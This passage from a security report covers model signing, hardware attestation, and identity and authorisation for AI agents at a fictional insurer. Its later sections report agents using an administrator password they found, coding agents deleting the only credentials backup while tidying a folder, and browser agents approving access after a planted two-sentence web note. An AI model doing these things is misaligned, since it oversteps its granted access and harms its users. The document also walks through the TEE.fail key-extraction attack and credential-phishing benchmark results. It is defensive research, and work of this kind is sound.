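| What the owner has to protect | The private key, ideally in an HSM | The account or build process that may log in |
| What a thief can do | Sign models until every verifier stops trusting the key | Sign models for as long as the thief can log in |
| How the owner notices | From the KMS log, if the key is in a KMS | From unexpected entries in the public log |
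| How the owner recovers | Sends a new public key to every verifier | Regains the account and tells verifiers which log entries to reject |

The package notes for *model-signing 1.1.1* advise signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and the log helps only if somebody does so. One-time keys also do not protect against an intruder who controls the release process, as LiteLLM's attackers did on 21 October.

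The login method is probably better for a company that publishes models to strangers, since they already know the company's name but have no safe way to receive its public key. Marlow signs models only for its own servers, so it can install one public key on all of them. Keeping the signing key in its KMS also avoids disclosing each release in a public log.

There is little evidence on how widely model signing has been adopted. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signing. OpenSSF lists Google's Kaggle as a second hub but describes that work as an experiment with a prototype. There appears to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face, which hosts far more models, or of how many users check signatures anywhere. The number of checks would be the more useful figure, because a signature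 has no effect unless someone checks it.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature reveals nothing about a model's training data, and it would be valid even if that data contained planted examples that make the model misbehave on a certain phrase. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signing as a basis for tamper-proof records about models. Such a record could include a signed list of training data, but it would contain only what the signer chose to claim.

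Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, somebody quantizes it, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Volunteers do much of this work and publish the results in a format called GGUF. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion from the published records and get an identical file.

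The answer was no for all 198 because none recorded the publisher's conversion environment, such as the compiler and its settings. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result partly reflects a limit of the format. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of the 198.

Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files of the most popular type. After they added two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary server processors and five of eight on Arm processors. The missing details were the recipe for individual layers and whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. Merging rounds the result once instead of twice, which can change the stored weights. Turning merging off, which is not the default, gave identical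 files on all the platforms they tested and raised the model's prediction error (its perplexity) by 0.06%.

Exact matches matter because an approximate comparison leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights among harmless rounding differences. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to the embeddings, the table that turns text into numbers. An attacker can also design full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, and even an exact match won't reveal this because an honest conversion reproduces the attack.

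The volunteer could sign the converted file, but that signature would show only who published it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same problem for fine-tuned models and for services that combine a base model with adapters, small files of extra weights. Every party that changes the model needs to sign its own contribution, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Marlow can avoid most of this by checking the signature on the original model, if it has one, doing its own conversion and fine-tuning, and signing the result.

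### How a server proves its state and receives the key

Encryption at rest no longer protects a model's weights once a server loads them. The weights are then normally unencrypted in memory, where the cloud provider's administrators or an intruder who controls the machine could copy them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's own operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, which is called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA offers a confidential mode for its GPUs.

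The KMS cannot directly check whether a remote server is using any of this, so it relies on signed reports whose signatures depend on keys inside the chips.

| Key | Where it is | What it signs | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel provisioning certification key (PCK) | An Intel-signed program on the processor | The machine's attestation key | Intel |
| Intel attestation key | A second Intel-signed program | Reports on virtual machines | The holder of the PCK |
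| AMD chip key (VCEK) | AMD's security processor, which derives it from the chip's secrets | Reports on virtual machines | AMD |
| AMD cloud key (VLEK) | The same processor, which loads it from AMD | The same reports, in place of the chip key | AMD, for one named cloud provider |
| NVIDIA device identity key | Fuses that NVIDIA burns into the GPU | The GPU's attestation key | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA attestation key | The GPU, which derives it at start-up | Reports on the GPU | The device identity key |

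*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, explains that the GPU derives its attestation key by mixing a secret fused into the chip with hashes of certain firmware. Changing that firmware therefore changes the key.

On one of Marlow's production servers, the whole exchange works as follows:

1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and records a hash of the software in it.
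2. A program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates. The chain has five, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The program requests a report that contains a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old one. The GPU signs a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings, and the program compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs.
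4. The virtual machine generates a key pair. It places a hash of the GPU's report and the new public key in a field of the processor's own report, and the processor's attestation key signs the whole report.
5. The KMS checks Intel's or AMD's certificates, the hash of the software, and the result for the GPU. If everything matches Marlow's policy, it encrypts the model's data key with the new public key, so only that virtual machine can read it.
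6. The virtual machine decrypts the model, checks Marlow's signature and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that combines the two reports in this way, because separate reports could come from different machines. *EnclaveX* (2026) covers the same chain of checks for Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The encrypted link matters because a model may need several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the connection to the processor and the connections between GPUs.

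Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an alternative in which the GPU itself obtains the key. The main processor then only passes on encrypted data and needs no protection. In the more common design above, the weights are briefly readable in the virtual machine, so both chips must be trustworthy.

The policy in step 5 needs as much protection as the key. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's provider writes the policy and a key-management authority applies it. Anyone who can edit the policy can add the hash of a program that copies the weights out, and the KMS will then release the key to that program without the attacker having to forge anything. Marlow should require two people to approve changes to the policy.

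Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons. NVIDIA warns that permanently disabling a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the repair and report a mismatch. Marlow's server would then get no key, and an engineer might loosen the attestation policy to restore service.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed how to steal Intel's signing key from a fully updated server. The attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), exploits the deterministic encryption that server processors use for memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can tell when a value repeats, but cannot read it.

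Researchers built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to force the processor to read it from memory instead of its cache.

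The target was the ECDSA signature that Intel's provisioning program makes. For every signature, the program picks a secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. The attackers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries, recognised which entry the program chose each time, and pieced together k. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

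s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

Here h is the hash of the signed data, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Once k is known, the equation gives d:

d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n

So a single signature is enough. With the PCK, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign reports for machines with no protection. Those reports passed as coming from a fully updated Intel processor. The team also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from somebody else's computer as its own. Step 4 above is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the main processor's report being trustworthy.

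The thief could buy a server of the same type as Marlow's, extract its attestation key, and forge a report with the software hash that Marlow's policy expects, all without touching Marlow's servers. They would also need a copy of the encrypted model and a way to send requests to Marlow's KMS. If the KMS accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, it will release the model's decryption key.

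On AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, but their summary does not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's design keeps the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. The Hacker News (2025)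 reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, but according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers have published the interposer's schematics.

### After TEE.fail

Since the hardware will stay vulnerable for years, the practical defence is to accept reports only from machines in known, guarded places. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the vendor's certificates tie the processor's attestation key to that identifier. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each identifier. The verifier checks the processor's report as usual, then looks for its identifier among the organisation's certificates.

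A forged report fails this test because the stolen key belongs to the thief's own processor, so the key's certificate carries the wrong identifier. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware. The Arm version ran only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

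AMD's cloud key serves a similar purpose by showing which cloud provider runs the machine, but it is meant for cloud providers and works only with SEV-SNP. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but only those with Intel processors. For Marlow, which rents servers from one large provider, either would be enough if the provider supports it. Sakurai's scheme suits an organisation with several kinds of processor, but it adds a new signing key that the organisation must protect.

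A list of approved machines doesn't stop an attacker who controls one of them. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack presented at USENIX Security 2026, in which a malicious cloud host interferes with how AMD's processors route memory during startup. The host can then read and change the memory of virtual machines that are meant to be protected, and forge their attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access, and the researchers report that it succeeds every time. The host's machines would all be on Marlow's list, so the remedy has to be a firmware update from AMD and a policy that rejects older versions.

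AMD has sometimes fixed problems that it considers out of scope, such as the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The attack could let someone run their own code on the security processor, which signs reports. AMD released updates for several generations of server processor in December 2025.

### What AI developers have published

Published accounts mostly describe designs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents early research on a design that stores model weights encrypted and decrypts them only in a small loader program, which runs in its own isolated virtual machine. Most of the software that serves the model runs outside that machine, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs that a secure build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed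 the code.

A key server releases the decryption keys after checking a report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records each stage of a machine's start-up, so forged Intel reports would not directly fool it. However, Anthropic also says it relies on its cloud providers for physical security, because sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established. TPMs have also had weaknesses. Sakurai points to TPM-Fail, an attack that required no physical access.

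The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic discusses the highest two of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for model weights. These levels are meant for dangerous models that skilled state-backed groups might try to steal. RAND's conditions include a TEE that resists physical attack, a key that the TEE generates and keeps, and signed code that auditors have checked for leaks. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks, so their current server processors do not meet the first condition on their own, and data centres have to rely on guards to prevent such attacks.

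Anthropic also mentions limiting how fast data can leave machines that hold readable weights, as a further safeguard. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second and 18 days at 10 megabits a second. The limit works even if every key has failed, provided somebody is watching the traffic.

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which an Intel service checks a report tied to the server's encryption key before customers send data. The main aim is to protect the customer, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists the model's provider and Cohere itself among the parties that should not see prompts or answers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design closer to Marlow's problem, in which the model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds, even on a customer's own hardware. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*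 describes encrypting and signing the weights before publishing them, and packing them in an encrypted container image.

### What scanners find

| Use | What ordinary scanners find | What they miss | What the inventory should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES-GCM calls and key lengths in code; master keys in the KMS | Data keys, repeated nonces, the number of messages per key | The master key for each model store; the rule for creating data keys |
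| Signing | Long-lived keys in the KMS; certificates in signature files | One-time keys; whether any server checks signatures | Which key or account may sign; which servers verify |
| Attestation | Verification libraries; vendors' root certificates in images | Keys in chips, temporary keys between chips, seeds that vendors hold | Processor identifiers, firmware versions, the release policy and who can edit it |

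Some of these results need interpretation. A scanner that reads a Sigstore signature file will find a certificate that expired ten minutes after it was issued, and may wrongly report a fault. If Marlow relies on its cloud provider's default storage encryption, the provider may own the master key, in which case a query of Marlow's own KMS will not list it.

The temporary keys are too numerous to record and disappear when their session ends, but the session's settings are worth recording. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists 44 keys that one H100 GPU and its driver derive from a shared secret for a single session, including 32 for the engines that copy data.

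Keys fixed in hardware do not fit the usual conditions for hygiene. Marlow cannot rotate an NVIDIA device identity key, and only NVIDIA can revoke its certificate. Marlow can still stop accepting the chip if it knows the chip's identifier and every server that uses it, so the KMS should log the identifier from each report it accepts. If the KMS released a key to a processor that Marlow's provider has never listed, that would be a strong sign of a forged report, and perhaps the only one before the model appears elsewhere.

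## Identities and credentials for workloads and AI agents

Marlow's KMS releases a model key to a server that has proved what software it is running, and the server never stores a password. Ordinary programs can get access in a similar way without special hardware. The platform that starts a program can already identify the program, so it can issue a credential that lasts minutes or hours. Other services accept that credential because they trust the platform.

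### Access without a stored secret

The main open standard for this is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which gives each program a name such as `spiffe://marlow.example/collector`. Its usual implementation, SPIRE, consists of a central server and a helper program on every machine. Suppose Marlow's nightly collector has to read an internal claims store:

1. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On a rented machine, it presents a document that the cloud provider has signed. The server checks the signature and issues the helper a short-lived certificate of its own.
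2. An administrator has already written a rule that links the collector's container and system account to its SPIFFE name.
3. The collector connects to the helper on the same machine and asks for its identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its container and account.
4. If the answers match the rule, the helper generates a key pair, and the SPIRE server signs a certificate for it that contains the SPIFFE name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it early.
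5. The collector opens a TLS connection to the claims store, and each side presents a certificate. The store checks the collector's certificate, reads the name and looks it up in its own list of permitted callers.

This works less well if a proxy sits between the two programs, because the proxy ends one TLS connection and starts another, so the store sees only the proxy's certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the collector can sign each request instead. SPIFFE also offers signed tokens that pass through proxies, but some of these are bearer tokens.

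Cloud providers offer a simpler equivalent, in which a program on a rented machine requests a short-lived token for that machine's identity from a special local address. The provider usually can't tell which process on the machine made the request, so an intruder in any program there may be able to get the same token.

Build systems use a similar exchange across two companies. Marlow's release job runs on GitHub and uploads container images to AWS. The old method was to store an AWS key in GitHub, where GhostAction's workflows looked for such keys. With workload identity, Marlow stores no key there:

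1. An administrator tells AWS to accept identity tokens from GitHub, but only for one repository and one branch.
2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs a token that names itself as issuer, AWS as audience, and the repository and branch as subject.
3. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the contents with the administrator's rule.
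4. AWS returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.

The rule in step 1 has to be narrow. If it named only Marlow's GitHub organisation, a job in any of the company's repositories could get the credentials, including one in a forgotten test project.

Each of these methods still depends on a key or account that somebody has to protect.

| Method | What the program presents | What remains at the bottom |
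|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | One-hour certificate | The SPIRE server's signing key; the cloud provider's key for machine documents |
| Cloud machine identity | Short-lived token from a local address | The provider's signing keys; accounts that can edit access rules |
| Build identity | Signed token, exchanged for temporary credentials | GitHub's signing key; accounts that can change the release job |

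Marlow can keep the SPIRE key in an HSM, but it has no control over GitHub's signing key. People's accounts are probably easier targets than the keys. The LiteLLM attacker used three engineers' accounts to change the release process in October, and a job that an attacker has altered on the right branch still receives a genuine identity token.

### One update to a record

An agent usually acts for a person, so its credentials have to identify both. Suppose the adjuster asks Marlow's agent to change the repair date on claim 4471. The model outputs a tool name and the new date. The agent program, the ordinary software around the model, then calls an MCP tool server, which sends the change to Marlow's repair register.

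The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent one API key for the register. The credential is then the same random string at each step. It contains no user, agent, claim or expiry date, and the register's log shows only that somebody used Marlow's key. Some people give an agent their own password instead, and then the log attributes everything the agent does to that person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, describes this kind of sharing as common and warns that it destroys accountability.

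OAuth, the protocol for delegated access, replaces the shared key with tokens that an authorisation server issues. The adjuster signs in and approves the agent, which receives a token for the tool server. The contents, with the time simplified, are:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.marlow.example",
  "sub": "adjuster-82",
  "client_id": "claims-agent",
  "aud": "tools.marlow.example",
  "scope": "claims:read claims:update",
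  "exp": "14:00"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person, `client_id` names the agent, and `aud` names the only service that should accept the token. The tool server should not forward it to the register. It sends the token to the authorisation server along with its own credential and asks for a replacement, a step called token exchange:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.marlow.example",
  "sub": "adjuster-82",
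  "act": {
    "sub": "tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "register.marlow.example",
  "scope": "claims:update",
  "exp": "13:12"
}
```

The outer `act` field names the program that is acting now, and the inner one names the program before it, so the register can log the adjuster, the tool server and the agent separately. The new token also has fewer permissions and expires sooner, because the tool server requested less. If the register belonged to an insurer with its own authorisation server, the tool server would first obtain a signed grant that the insurer's server accepts, then exchange it for a token there.

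Neither token specifies claim 4471, so the agent could use them to change any claim that the adjuster may change. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can add such details to a token, but they limit the agent only if the register checks them.

The third arrangement is a credential broker, a separate service that holds the credentials and makes the authenticated call. The agent program sends the broker its own workload identity, the name of a connector (a stored connection to one service) and the change to make. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential and sends the request to the register. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires one part of this arrangement, that the model never has access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools, so that hostile text cannot cause it to reveal them.

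| | Shared key | OAuth with token exchange | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model may see | The key, if it is in the instructions or a tool prints it | No credential, if the agent program keeps the token to itself | The connector's name |
| What the agent program sends | The key | Token naming the adjuster, the agent and the tool server | Its own identity and the connector's name |
| What the register receives | The same key | New token naming the adjuster, the tool server and the agent | Whatever the broker holds, either a key or a token |
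| What the register's log shows | Marlow's key | All three names | The broker's account, unless it uses a token for each person |
| What remains at the bottom | The key | The authorisation server's signing key | The broker's store and the rules for using it |

Marlow could also combine the last two, with a broker that obtains a separate token for each adjuster.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a small test of a broker, run by the company that makes it. On 27 September 2026, its researchers ran code in the product's sandbox with one connector at a time and made 16 checks. The code called GitHub successfully without containing a credential. The researchers found no credential in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations, or in the responses from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. A second connector did not expose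 its key, but it did not work because the service required the key in the URL and the broker put it in a header. The test did not cover redirects, which a hostile server could use to try to send the credential elsewhere.

The researchers also scored eight risks on a 25-point scale, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because a broker will use a key with too many permissions for anyone it trusts.

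A broker helps only with credentials that go through it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent programs pass a script's printed output to the model. A developer who prints a key while debugging may therefore put it into the model's context, and from there into transcripts and logs.

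### Tokens bound to a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to tie a token to the agent program's private key, and NIST points to it as a protection against token theft. The program generates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the access token. For every request, the program signs a short proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the proof's key matches the hash in the token and that nobody has used the proof before.

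Malicious code on the client's machine may still be able to use the key there. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a stronger arrangement, which nobody has fully built yet. A separate program would hold one hardware-protected key for each combination of agent and service, and would sign only for processes it had started. The software around the model would read the service's address from the live connection, so the model could not send a signature to a fake site by mistake. A person would approve the agent's limits in advance with a passkey (a login key stored on their own device) and approve risky actions one at a time.

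The paper applies the idea to past thefts by argument alone. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running the AI tools already installed there. Keys locked in hardware could not have left those machines, but malware that started before the company noticed could still have requested signatures from that hardware. The paper also concedes that some operating systems cannot reliably show which program started a process.

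### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP uses OAuth for servers that clients reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of 28 July, sets out the sequence:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that names its authorisation server, usually along with the permissions (scopes) the client needs.
2. The client identifies itself to that authorisation server and opens a browser window in which the user approves the request. The client has to name the MCP server it wants the token for.
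3. If the reply names its issuer, the client checks that this is the authorisation server it asked. It then trades the reply for an access token.
4. The MCP server accepts the token only if the authorisation server issued it for that MCP server. It must not accept or pass on any other token.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the issuer check in step 3 as one of six changes in the July revision, none of them new to OAuth. The check matters more for agents because one client may deal with dozens of servers and, without the check, could confuse their replies.

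Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and servers running on the user's machine take their credentials from the environment instead. MCP also does not define how a server logs in to the services behind it (Stack Overflow, 2026), so in the example Marlow has to design its own token exchange with the register.

Many servers skip even the part that MCP does define. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names and addresses.

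The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Problems with dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorisation server, affected 96.6% of them. The team tested only servers with this feature, so the figure doesn't describe OAuth servers in general. The July revision discourages the feature but keeps it for older systems.

Estimates of the share of servers that use OAuth vary with the sample. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (92%) lacked it. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 8.5% used OAuth and 53% used static keys or personal tokens. Published code includes many projects that nobody runs, so Zhou and colleagues' estimate of 30% is probably the best guide to live servers.

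### What identity cannot fix

Even a perfect identity system would not show whether the adjuster wanted a particular request or whether hidden instructions in an email had prompted it.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents by adding a two-sentence note to a web page. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, across two commercial models, the agents approved access or registered a connection that the user's task had never mentioned. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when the model was told that only the user's task could authorise a grant. When the service checked each request against a list of what the task had named, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the forbidden request every time. Legitimate requests still went through. This defence requires someone to translate each user's ordinary-language task into an accurate list.

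Permissions also build up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authority drift" and notes that an OAuth scope such as `files.read` does not specify a purpose, permitted recipients or when the task ends. MCP adds to the problem because, when an agent needs another permission, the client should request the new scope together with all the earlier ones so that work in progress does not fail. An agent that needed to read claims on Monday and send mail on Thursday will then have both permissions in one token on Friday.

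Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that allows reading documents and sending email but doesn't forbid emailing confidential documents to outsiders. The paper also notes that nested `act` fields record who passed a task to whom, but token exchange doesn't require each program to receive fewer permissions than the one before.

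An agent that lacks permission for an action can also ask an agent that has it to act on its behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a confused deputy failure and considers language models especially prone to it, because they tend to treat a request from another program as legitimate. It also warns about agents that keep running after someone has stopped the agent that started them.

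Asking a person to approve each action helps only up to a point. NIST expects that people who see constant requests will click "allow" without reading them, as some already do with login prompts. Kasselman and colleagues say a click in the agent's own window should not count as permission. The authorisation server must record the approval and issue a token for it, because otherwise the register has no evidence that anyone approved the action.

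### Experiments with credentials in reach

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tests whether agents send passwords to fake websites. The researchers gave seven models a fictional user's accounts at up to 15 invented services. In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the user only asked it to sort the inbox, which contained one phishing message or one genuine message among unrelated mail. Each fake site had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled address or an unencrypted connection. The researchers counted a leak only if account data reached the fake site.

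| Model | Leaks when asked to log in | Genuine logins not completed | Leaks while sorting mail | Genuine messages not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

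The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of the cases where the user asked it to log in. The results in the last column are better than they look, because the benchmark counts it as a failure when the agent leaves a genuine message alone. Leaving it alone is a reasonable choice, since nobody had asked the agent to log in anywhere.

Leak rates depended heavily on the type of warning sign. When the user asked it to log in, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address but in 90.6% of cases where the address was right and the connection lacked encryption. Without those unencrypted cases, its overall rate would have been about 23% instead of 31%. Most models leaked less when they were given the correct address and told to compare it with the site's. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, which is still too high for real passwords. A broker that sends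 each credential only to the address registered for it, over a valid encrypted connection, would in principle prevent leaks to all eight kinds of fake site.

Agents sometimes also use credentials that nobody gave them. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents worked under a restricted database account while a settings table held an administrator's password. Over 4,032 trials, the password appeared in the agent's results 106 times, and the agent then used it 24 times (23%). All 24 cases came from two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B (20) and Gemma-4-12B (4), so the rate is weak evidence about the strongest models.

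The experiment designed to measure this behaviour produced no cases in 288 trials, because the agents never came across the password. But in 127 of those trials the agent tried to log in under a guessed name such as `admin` or `root`, and the database refused every attempt. Marlow can get the same protection by keeping administrators' passwords out of anything an agent can read and by giving no default account a guessable password.

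Agents can also do damage without an attacker or a stolen credential. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an informal request to tidy a folder that contained two junk files and the only backup of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup. This is a single scenario, but a token limited to that folder would not have prevented the loss.

### Vercel, April 2026

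An outsider can also misuse a permission that an employee gave to an AI tool. This happened at the hosting company Vercel, exposing environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Trend Micro traces the Vercel breach to a password-stealing malware infection in about February 2026 at Context.ai, a small company that makes AI tools. Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its AWS account in March. It later learned that the attacker had probably also taken some consumer users' OAuth tokens. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the company said the attacker appears to have used one of those tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

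According to Vercel (2026), one of its employees used the tool. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and moved through Vercel's internal systems until they could list and decrypt customers' variables. Vercel disclosed the theft on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October.

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so Context.ai would not have appeared on a list of Vercel's suppliers. The permission was recorded only in Google's list of which outside apps could access which accounts. Vercel later published the app's identifier so that other organisations could search for it, since the attack may have affected hundreds of users. A company with app identifiers in its inventory could have searched at once and revoked the permission. Such an inventory could also have shown in advance that an unreviewed AI tool had access to an employee's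 work account, though it would not have prevented the theft at Context.ai.

### An agent's entry in the inventory

Marlow's adjuster gave its own agent a similar permission when she clicked "allow" for her mailbox. The entry for that agent could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | SPIFFE name; client ID at each authorisation server |
| Owner | A named manager in claims software |
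| Acts for | Claims adjusters, each with a separate permission |
| Runs on | Container, agent program and model version |
| Connections and scopes | Mailbox: read and send; repair register: update |
| Who approved each one, and when | Adjuster 82, 4 November 2026 |
| Credentials and their lifetimes | Access token bound to a key, 1 hour; refresh token, 30 days |
| Copies held elsewhere | None |
| Actions that need approval | Sending mail to a new address |
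| Other agents it may start | None |
| How to stop it | Disable the client ID, revoke each permission, end running tasks |

Outside tools such as Context.ai's also need entries, but with fewer fields because Marlow can't know what they run on. Many agents exist for only a few minutes, so Marlow should record the rule that creates them instead of each copy, as it does for training jobs.

Existing systems already hold most of the fields. The authorisation server lists clients and scopes, and the broker lists connections. Administrators can also export the list of outside apps that staff have connected to their work accounts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends also recording how sensitive the data is and how to replace each credential.

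Logs also have to distinguish the agent from the user. For each event, Kasselman and colleagues require at least the agent's identifier, the user, the service, the action and decision, the time and a number that links related events. They also advise services to log a token's hash instead of the token. If LiteLLM's gateway had done this, it would have kept GitHub tokens out of its logs. Logs can't distinguish the agent from the user if the agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account, because they then contain only the employee's name.

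### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three security companies, argue that existing workload identity and OAuth apply to AI agents, because an agent is a workload that consults a language model and calls tools until the task ends. Tabata takes the same view of MCP. NIST also wants to build on existing standards, though it expects them to change.

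*AI Identity* (2026) disagrees, arguing that OAuth's assumptions about a human user don't hold for agents, so developers end up replaying the user's token or issuing broad static keys. But the remedy it describes, token exchange with separate fields for user and agent, is part of OAuth. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) want independent identities for agents, but they build on WIMSE, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) workload-identity effort that Kasselman and colleagues also use.

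*Agent Authenticator* raises the more serious objection that workload identity doesn't provide for a human approver and works poorly on developers' laptops. Marlow's collector runs on a platform that can confirm its identity, but a coding agent on a laptop has no such platform between it and the developer's account.

For agents on servers, the case for existing identity standards is stronger. The remaining problem is deciding what an agent may do. A certificate tied to the collector's code is good evidence of what the collector will do, because the code determines its behaviour. But an agent can act differently after reading one email, even if its code is unchanged, and a new identity format would not alter that. Kasselman and colleagues treat how to translate a task into permissions as out of scope for their draft. They also concede that the standard they recommend for asking a user's approval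 does not fit confirmations in the middle of a task.

In 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's IETF record. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard.

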